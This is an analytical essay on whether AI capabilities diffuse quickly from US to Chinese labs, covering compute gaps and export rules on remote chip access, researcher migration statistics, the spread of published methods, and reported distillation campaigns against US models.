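Training runs use only part of a lab's chips, so its total stock is a better guide to how much it can experiment. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China but not those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so it does not measure all the computing power they can use.

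Estimates by Epoch AI suggest that all the companies in China combined had hardly more computing power at the end of 2025 than OpenAI, the largest US lab. Epoch measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was roughly a third of the country's total, which would put the total at about two million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million at the same time, a 17-fold increase in two years, and that the five US labs it covers used 6.1 million together. All these figures have wide margins of error.

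Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. This is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, described the situation in similar terms at a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026. He said that US labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. He added that meeting daily demand already took up most of what Chinese labs had, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which cites an article in the South China Morning Post. Lin had an interest in asking for more chips, but the spending figures for Zhipu and MiniMax fall within the range he gave.

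His second point means the gap in experiments is larger than the gap in chips. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of OpenAI's computing power and only 20% of that left for research, its researchers would have 2% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's researchers have 50%, or 25 times as much.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could make up part of the difference by renting computing time. US officials had earlier advised that selling computing time was a service and fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

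The rule that took effect on 19 November sets the limit in "total processing performance" (TPP), which for a single chip is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data centre needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. By the same calculation, the limit is about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, close to the figure of 330 in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

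The limit also applies to several data centres that share work, according to the National Law Review, and to chips installed before the rule if their owner later starts renting them out in this way. Companies that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A licence is also needed if someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’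 remote access*.

The limit is tight for frontier work but allows smaller projects. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain, so repeating that on 750 similar chips would take about five months. V4-Pro would take more than a year. A Chinese lab could still run many small experiments on rented chips. Tests at close to full size show whether an idea works in a large model, and the lab would have to run those in China or wait for a licence. As of early December 2026, it was too soon to see any effect on released models, and the effect will depend largely on how many licences the US grants.

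### The argument that scarcity taught efficiency

Some people argue that the shortage of chips has made Chinese engineers better at using computing power efficiently than Americans who never had to economise. eWeek reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, called Chinese developers experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible". DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's earlier o1 took perhaps ten times as much, though the o1 figure is speculative.

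DeepSeek's engineers learned to work around the slow connections between the chips that Nvidia made for China, which a US lab with better chips had less reason to do. But scarcity does not reliably produce good models. Alibaba's M6-10T and Huawei's PanGu-Σ were both trained with ingenious methods on about 500 chips, and neither came near the frontier. DeepSeek was one of the better-equipped companies in China because its parent had bought 10,000 A100s before the export controls. That early supply contributed at least as much to DeepSeek's record as the later shortage did.

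Scarcity would close the gap only if it also gave Chinese labs an advantage that US labs couldn't share. DeepSeek published its methods, so a US lab with ten times the compute can adopt them and keep its lead in compute. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and US labs have more chips for the experiments needed to find new methods.

A lab that is behind might need fewer experiments because it can see what has worked for others. If so, it should be able to use a larger share of its computing budget for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Zhipu's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Even a lab that knows the right method still has to train a new model, which takes months, and its rivals also advance during that time.

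Epoch concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, though training on the outputs of US models could make up a good part of it. Yao thinks Chinese labs are good at improving existing approaches but still unwilling to take risks on new ones. Lin's account suggests a more practical reason, which is that serving users leaves the labs with few chips for research that may fail.

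## How many researchers in US labs were trained in China

The third step in the argument for fast diffusion is that many researchers in US labs studied in China, so labs in both countries draw on the same pool of talent. Studies of conference papers support this, finding that roughly a third or more of the authors working in the US took their first degree in China. Much less is known about the staff of particular labs. Even a reliable figure would not show how much US know-how reaches China, because most of these researchers have stayed in the United States.

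### What "trained in China" can mean

There are at least four ways to define the group: by birthplace, country of first degree, country of doctorate, or past work at a Chinese lab. Birthplace is a guide to language and family ties. The first degree shows which country's universities selected and taught the student. Most researchers learn to do research during their doctorate. Those who have worked at a Chinese lab may know how that lab trains its models.

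The choice of measure greatly changes the Chinese share of the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Five of the twelve were of Chinese descent, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Two of them, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai, took their first degrees in China, at Zhejiang University and Tsinghua. Greg Yang comes from Hunan province but studied at Harvard, while Jimmy Ba and Yuhuai Wu studied in Canada. The Chinese share is therefore 42% by descent, 17% by first degree and zero by doctorate, since Zhang got his in Toronto and Dai got his in Pittsburgh. Counting by former employer can also mislead, since it would include Dario Amodei, who worked for Baidu in California.

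Most studies classify researchers by where they earned their first degree, which is easy to find in public profiles. In this section, "Chinese-trained" means that a researcher earned their first degree in China, unless a source counts differently.

### Counts of conference authors

The best-known figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The number of Chinese-trained authors there rose from around 100 in 2009, or 14% of all authors, to nearly 1,000 in 2018, or a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*.

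MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, then studied the conferences of 2019 and 2022. It drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up the authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. MacroPolo counted graduate students under the country where they study and Hong Kong as part of China. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the Chinese-trained share of all authors rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022.

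Two counts cover the December 2025 conference. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a larger random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the other count in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. They tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors from 2025 and 3,153 of the 9,617 from 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

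| Conference | Study | Authors in the study | First degree in China | Now in China | Now in the US | Chinese-trained authors who are in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |
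| 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |

The two 2025 studies differ by six percentage points on the share of researchers trained in China, and their samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Ma and Yang's sample is not random, because they could track only authors who kept a structured profile of their education and employment, and authors from some countries may be more likely to keep one. The studies agree closely on the proportion of Chinese-trained authors who are in China.

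The Chinese-trained share of authors who work in the US was 27% in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts it at 38% in 2022. The Economist's figure for 2025 is 35%, about the same as the share with an American first degree. MacroPolo's margin of error is too wide to tell whether the share really fell after 2022, and in the Carnegie data it rose by four points between 2022 and 2025, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

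This share grew even though a larger share of Chinese-trained researchers stayed at home, because China trained so many more of them. Hindustan Times reports that Ma and Yang tracked 1,460 Chinese-trained authors for 2022 and 5,903 for 2025. The proportion outside China fell from 43% to 31%, but their number nearly tripled, from about 630 to about 1,830. The number of tracked authors working in the US grew by a factor of only 2.4, to about 3,500. Even if all 1,830 worked in the US, they would make up 52% of the tracked authors there, so the true share must be lower.

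Conference authors do not necessarily work at AI labs. They include professors, doctoral students and researchers at companies that have never trained a large language model. Publishing habits also distort the comparison. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, as The Economist points out. The leading US labs have become secretive and publish less, so a person who has spent three years on the pretraining of GPT-5 may not appear in the data.

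### What is known about individual labs

No US lab appears to publish how many of its researchers studied in China, so outsiders must work from lists of names. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the share among US-based conference authors, even though it also counts people who took only a later degree in China.

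Part of the reason is that the list includes staff in marketing, design and management. But 15% of 483 is about 72 people. Even if all of them were researchers, they would make up 35% of the researchers on the list only if there were about 200 or fewer in total. This is possible, but checking it would require knowing what each person did. The conference figures may well overstate the Chinese-trained share at OpenAI.

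The share was much higher at Meta's new superintelligence lab. When Meta presented the lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. Seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). All seven took their first degrees there, at Tsinghua and other leading universities, then went to the US for graduate study. A longer, leaked list of the lab's staff described half of them as being from China. Meta chose these people individually and reportedly made them very large offers, so they are not typical of the staff at US labs or even at Meta.

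Most of the 11 came from OpenAI or Google. Their move probably did spread know-how, but from one US company to another.

There seems to be no count for Google or Anthropic comparable to The Economist's for OpenAI. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people but not where they studied, and Anthropic usually publishes its model reports without naming individual authors.

### Most who went to the US have stayed

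Until 2018, about nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed an AI doctorate in the US were still there five years later, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Tensions between the two countries then grew, and a newer study tested whether these researchers had started to leave.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then studying or working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. With a group of this size, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%.

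Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those at companies worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Those training frontier models must therefore have been a fairly small part of the 87.

The Economist's figures seem to show a much higher rate of return to China. Among Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12% were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. But this group includes people who studied in any foreign country, and many may have gone home straight after their degree without working in a US lab. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were in the US at a given time, which is closer to what the argument about know-how needs. The Economist's figures are more useful for showing the trend, which is clearly upwards.

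The widely repeated ratio of 30 to 1 shows that China attracts few foreign AI researchers and has no bearing on how many Chinese researchers return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the US in 2025, only one researcher moved from the US to China, which could suggest that hardly anyone goes back. The summary in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) refers instead to people who made "the opposite journey", apparently foreigners who went to work in China. The other Carnegie figures fit this reading. About 4,100 of the tracked authors work in China and 97% of them are Chinese-trained, which leaves only about 120 people from all other countries.

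### Where DeepSeek's staff came from

Another approach is to start with a successful Chinese lab and trace its staff's careers back. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that also records the institutions authors list on them, and found usable information for 201.

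Of these 201, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been at a US institution, 31 of them for just one year. The remaining 41 had been at institutions abroad, but not in the US. A June 2026 update by the Hoover Institution added two later papers, including the one on V4, which raised the number of people to 356. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5%) had never been at one outside China, and 80 (30%) had been at one in the US.

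These figures are less reliable than they appear. They depend on OpenAlex correctly identifying which papers under the same name belong to one person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The first study's list of US institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells, where future DeepSeek engineers are unlikely to have worked. The study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved between China and the US several times, although he studied in Hangzhou and founded his companies there. Fifteen people's current institution was supposedly in the US while DeepSeek was publishing their work.

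Most such errors would credit people with foreign experience they never had, so the share of home-grown staff is probably higher than 55%. The Economist's finding that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China fits this. Another limitation is that the list of names includes people who labelled data or worked on legal compliance. On the V3 paper, only 148 of the 197 people listed worked in research and engineering.

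Zegart and Johnston's data cannot support their conclusion that the US trains researchers and then fails to keep them. They found that most of the DeepSeek authors with US experience ended up in China, but they looked only at people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, and nearly all such people live in China. This excluded anyone who studied in the US and then joined Google. Measuring how many people leave the US requires starting with a group that is in the US, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

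Good evidence supports the two studies' other conclusion, that China can now educate researchers who build a competitive model without having studied or worked in the US. Hoover infers from this that visa restrictions and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap, according to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026).

### Microsoft's lab in Beijing

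Some researchers gained experience at a US company without leaving China. In 1998 Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia, which became one of the best places in the country to learn AI research.

Its most famous result is ResNet, a type of neural network for recognising images that He Kaiming and three colleagues presented in 2015. Very deep networks had been hard to train because adding more layers eventually made them worse. The team let each block of layers learn only a correction to its input:

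output = input + correction

When a block has nothing useful to add, training can push its correction to about zero so that the input passes through unchanged, and extra layers no longer hurt performance. Nearly all large language models use this technique. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), *Nature* found that the ResNet paper was the most cited study of this century.

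Four researchers at one lab developed ResNet, and their experience ended up in both China and the United States. He Kaiming studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, later moved to Facebook in California, and is now a professor at MIT who also works for Google DeepMind. Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian stayed in China and joined or founded companies there. Zhang is now chief scientist of StepFun, a start-up that trains large language models.

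Other former staff joined the organisations behind the early Chinese models. Besides Tsinghua's Tang Jie, they include Wang Zhongyuan, who now heads the Beijing Academy, according to The Washington Times (2025). Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, did his doctorate in a joint programme run by the lab and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. OpenAlex lists him at Microsoft's lab in Britain, which is another reason to use its records with care.

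The lab also helped through its publications. DeepNorm, which kept the training of GLM-130B stable, came from a group there.

Tsinghua's FastMoE and Alibaba's work on routing tokens to experts were useful contributions of their own. An opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, therefore exaggerates when it claims that the Chinese AI papers that mattered in those years generally came from Microsoft's lab, while Chinese universities adapted American ideas. The lab is still good evidence that a US company's way of doing research can spread within China. Studies of migration miss this spread because nobody crosses a border. The lab was probably less useful for learning to run very large training jobs, because it was best known for new methods, which its researchers could test on much smaller models.

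### Senior people who went back

The number of researchers who return to China matters less if the few who do are the most knowledgeable. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind who had been at Google for about 17 years, to lead basic research at Seed, its AI division. Later that year Yao Shunyu, who had studied at Tsinghua and Princeton before joining OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin had made a similar move earlier, from Pittsburgh back to Beijing. KrASIA reports that Chinese companies also recruit at NeurIPS.

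A second AI researcher named Yao Shunyu, who also graduated from Tsinghua, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in the same year and stayed in the US. A database that matches people by name could easily merge the two into one person who had worked at all four companies.

Of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Only 3 of the 87 who stayed in the US founded a company. The returnees may have done well partly because Chinese firms offer them more senior jobs than they could get in the US. If so, a returning researcher has more influence on how a lab trains its models than an equally able one who stays.

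Ma, the Carnegie author, told an interviewer that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels and that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have made the country an attractive place to work, InfoCom reports. Young researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist much the same and said they also wanted to be near their families. Some complained of long hours and fierce competition in China, and some still thought the US was better for research.

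People also move in both directions. Li Yaqi, who studies AI policy in Singapore, speaks of "brain circulation" instead of brain drain in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. CNA's interviews suggest that movement has become more selective and political but has not simply reversed.

### Limits on movement

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries. From 2018 the US considered restrictions on Chinese students and introduced some of them, and many students had to wait a long time for visa renewals. Since 2020 it has refused visas to some graduate students and researchers connected with institutions it links to the Chinese military. US prosecutors also charged some Chinese researchers, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US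 government, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

In 2025 Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China, according to The Economist. That September the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which US companies commonly use to hire skilled workers from abroad.

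These measures may not show in the conference data yet. Most of the people in the 2025 sample decided to study or work in the US years before, so a fall in new arrivals would take time to reduce the number of established researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer people are coming, but their result has the same limitation because it concerns people who were already in the US in 2019.

China restricts travel too. InfoCom describes rules that let authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if those citizens break export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. In March 2025, US media reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The government has also tried to attract researchers with a visa for foreign scientists and research grants, and has offered those who return salaries of more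 than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and help with housing.

The two policies may work against each other, because a Chinese researcher at Google who is considering a job in Beijing has to ask whether they could leave again. US visa rules can also backfire. Graduates who cannot get permission to stay take their American training home. Students who never come to the US learn from Chinese teachers instead, which, judging by DeepSeek, is less of a disadvantage than it once was.

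### From the share to the flow of know-how

The large Chinese-trained share is good evidence that Chinese universities produce able researchers. But students who go abroad had to win a place at a foreign university, and often a scholarship, so their success is not much evidence of the average graduate's ability. The rise in the number of authors who stay in China is stronger evidence that the universities train researchers well, since it does not depend on who leaves.

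The share of researchers in US labs who were trained in China is poor evidence that know-how flows back, because a Tsinghua graduate takes what they learn at OpenAI to China only if they move back. If every Chinese-trained researcher in the US stayed for life, the direct transfer to Chinese labs would be the same whether their share was 35% or 70%.

The number of Chinese-trained researchers who leave US labs for China each year might be small. Suppose a US lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 350 trained in China. If those 350 move to China at the same rate as Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 10% over six years, about six will leave each year. At 17%, the upper end of the plausible range, about ten will. The rate at frontier labs may be lower, since they pay more than universities, or higher, since Chinese companies most want to recruit from them.

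Even six people a year could bring a new employer useful knowledge, depending on what they worked on. A former head of pretraining can explain which approaches failed, which may save months of experiments, while six recent graduates who worked on the chatbot's user interface could tell it little about this. It also matters when they left, because methods change quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 could not have brought the method behind o1, which OpenAI presented a year later.

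A useful study would therefore track everyone who worked on training models at the leading US labs on a given date, recording how many later joined Chinese labs, in what role and after how long. It would also compare Chinese labs that hired such people with similar labs that did not. If the labs that hired them improved faster soon afterward, returning researchers would be an important way for knowledge to reach Chinese labs. If many researchers returned but the labs that hired them improved no faster, that would suggest Chinese labs already knew most of what the newcomers could teach them.

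Contacts such as former classmates could also pass on knowledge without anybody moving. A hint that an approach works can help a competitor a lot. Nobody has measured how often this happens. US labs forbid their staff to share confidential methods, and most people have a strong reason to comply because they risk losing a very well-paid job.

Capabilities can evidently spread to Chinese labs quickly without many researchers returning from US labs. Moonshot's founder was one who did, but DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team produced a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first.

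## Learning from published research and from the outputs of US models

Chinese labs can learn from US papers and models without anyone changing jobs or crossing a border. They can learn how to build a model from published research. By training on a US model's answers, they can also give their own models some of its abilities directly, but only while they have access to it.

### How one method spread

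Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot adapted for Kimi K2, shows how quickly a published idea can spread. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the US, and his collaborators published the method and its code in late 2024, after testing it on small models. At each training step, an optimizer calculates a table of changes for every table of parameters. A few strong patterns usually dominate these changes. Muon evens out the strength of the patterns before applying the changes, so the model also learns from the weaker patterns.

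In February 2025 Moonshot reported that the optimizer Muon needed two additions to work well in larger models. One shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. The other scales the updates to each parameter matrix according to its shape. With these additions, Moonshot needed about half as much compute as with the standard optimizer to reach the same loss. Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, released that July, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in April 2026.

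The idea went from a US researcher's website to one of China's largest models in less than a year. Because the idea was published, Moonshot did not have to discover it, but its engineers still had to find out through experiments how to make it work at scale.

US developers have also learned from Chinese research. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method that scores each of a model's attempts at a question relative to the others. DeepSeek later used it to train R1, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used it to train its open model OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025.

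US companies use finished Chinese models too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, based its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model and could offer it for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for theirs, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are now building products on Chinese open models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the companies had no need to copy them in secret. Their choice is evidence that Chinese models are good value, but not that they match the best US models.

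### What US labs stopped publishing

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its training data and the number of tokens. OpenAI left all of these out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, along with the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. Google published the size and token count of PaLM in April 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 a year later. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it also hid the model's full reasoning from users.

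Chinese labs could partly make up for this with research from companies that still published. The first Qwen and DeepSeek models followed the design of Meta's Llama. By 2025 Chinese labs were also learning from each other. Moonshot, for example, based K2's design on DeepSeek's V3.

A lab can also learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1.

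Secrecy may have slowed Chinese labs, even though they followed a published and an unpublished US method about equally quickly. Alibaba took about four months to reproduce and improve Google's published method for mixture-of-experts models in 2021, and DeepSeek took four months to follow o1, whose method OpenAI had not published. But DeepSeek already had its reinforcement learning method seven months before OpenAI presented o1, so it did not start from zero. The comparison also includes only ideas that outsiders managed to reproduce, and outsiders cannot measure a US lab's lead on a method it has kept secret.

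### How training on another model's answers works

In distillation, a developer that owns both the teacher model and the student can give the student the teacher's internal numbers, as Baidu did with Titan. A developer that can only use the teacher over the internet gets text, and trains on it much as on any other text:

1. It collects questions or tasks in the areas where the student should improve.
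2. It gets the teacher's answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict each token of the remaining answers from the question and the tokens before it.

In the last step, the student's loss for one answer is

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's words more likely. Reasoning is especially valuable because the student gets an example of every intermediate step, whereas a bare answer shows only where the steps should end.

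A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. It can generate new tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts at tasks that no program can check, such as writing.

DeepSeek demonstrated distillation unusually clearly with its own model, R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers and published their scores, which Epoch AI compares.

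| Model | Active parameters | AIME (school competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

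This took only about 4 billion tokens. By the compute rule, one pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student costs

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

about a 400th of GPT-3's training compute. But Alibaba had already pretrained the student on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4,500 times as much. Distillation was cheap because it came at the end of an expensive process.

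### What distillation cannot pass on

The scores in the table fall quickly in the smallest models, especially on the harder tests. A student model needs enough capacity and prior knowledge to learn from the teacher's examples. Distillation can also make a model look better than it is, because developers can choose examples that resemble well-known tests. According to Epoch, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

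Imitation is also a limited way to learn long tasks, such as fixing a fault in a large program. The student model will make mistakes that the teacher model never made, so the teacher's examples do not show how to recover from them. Learning to recover requires reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which takes chips, many realistic tasks and software to run them. Engineers also cannot learn from a model's answers how to keep thousands of chips working or stop a training run from becoming unstable.

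Epoch AI estimates that distillation could cut the compute a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but the evidence is patchy. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size with a sixth of the tokens, but their developers used several methods besides distillation, so distillation accounts for only part of the saving. The saving can be far larger on single tests. Matching the distilled models' MATH scores through more pretraining would take several orders of magnitude more compute, while matching their GPQA scores would take only several times more.

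### What US companies and agencies allege

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models as early as January 2025, when R1 appeared. The first detailed figures came from Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

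- MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges, mainly about programming and the use of software tools;
- Moonshot: over 3.4 million, about reasoning, tools, programming, data analysis and images;
- DeepSeek: over 150,000, about reasoning, grading answers and finding politically safe replies to questions that are sensitive in China.

Anthropic said it identified the companies from technical data about the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

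The three campaigns differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.2 billion. Moonshot's total would be several times the amount used to distill R1, while DeepSeek's would be less than a third of that amount. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek's may have been shorter, since a grade takes few tokens. Still, these figures make distillation from Claude a much better explanation for progress at MiniMax or Moonshot than at DeepSeek.

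On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai). By mid-2026 Zhipu had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

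The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. They do not publish the data needed to check this, such as how many tokens each company took or what share of its training data those tokens made up. Billions of tokens are few compared with the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, but they could be a large part of the data used in post-training.

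Some of the agencies' claims also fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of these came out after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models. Three of them (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did not come out until August or September 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have affected only the last stage of training.

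The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But 4 billion tokens of such data would cost only $40,000 at $10 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o's output in late 2024. DeepSeek would have avoided a much larger cost by not having to develop the teacher model, which OpenAI paid for.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that a campaign targeting the hidden reasoning of its models had begun in the first week of July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not disclose how many requests succeeded or how many of the users had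 links to Moonshot. The number of requests is tiny compared with Anthropic's figures, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's reasoning contributed much to a Moonshot model.

A month later, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies these as an upgraded V4.1-Flash, released on 17 October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report cites unnamed people with direct knowledge.

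### The replies, and what outsiders can confirm

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. DeepSeek had earlier made a narrower denial, saying it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek immediately answered Reuters' questions about Astra.

The Chinese government called the US accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It accused the US of seeking a monopoly. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

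The government is right that the technique is common. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that prominent early reasoning research outside these companies built on Google's Gemini. The dispute is about permission. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Breaking such terms is not necessarily illegal, and no court has ruled on these accusations.

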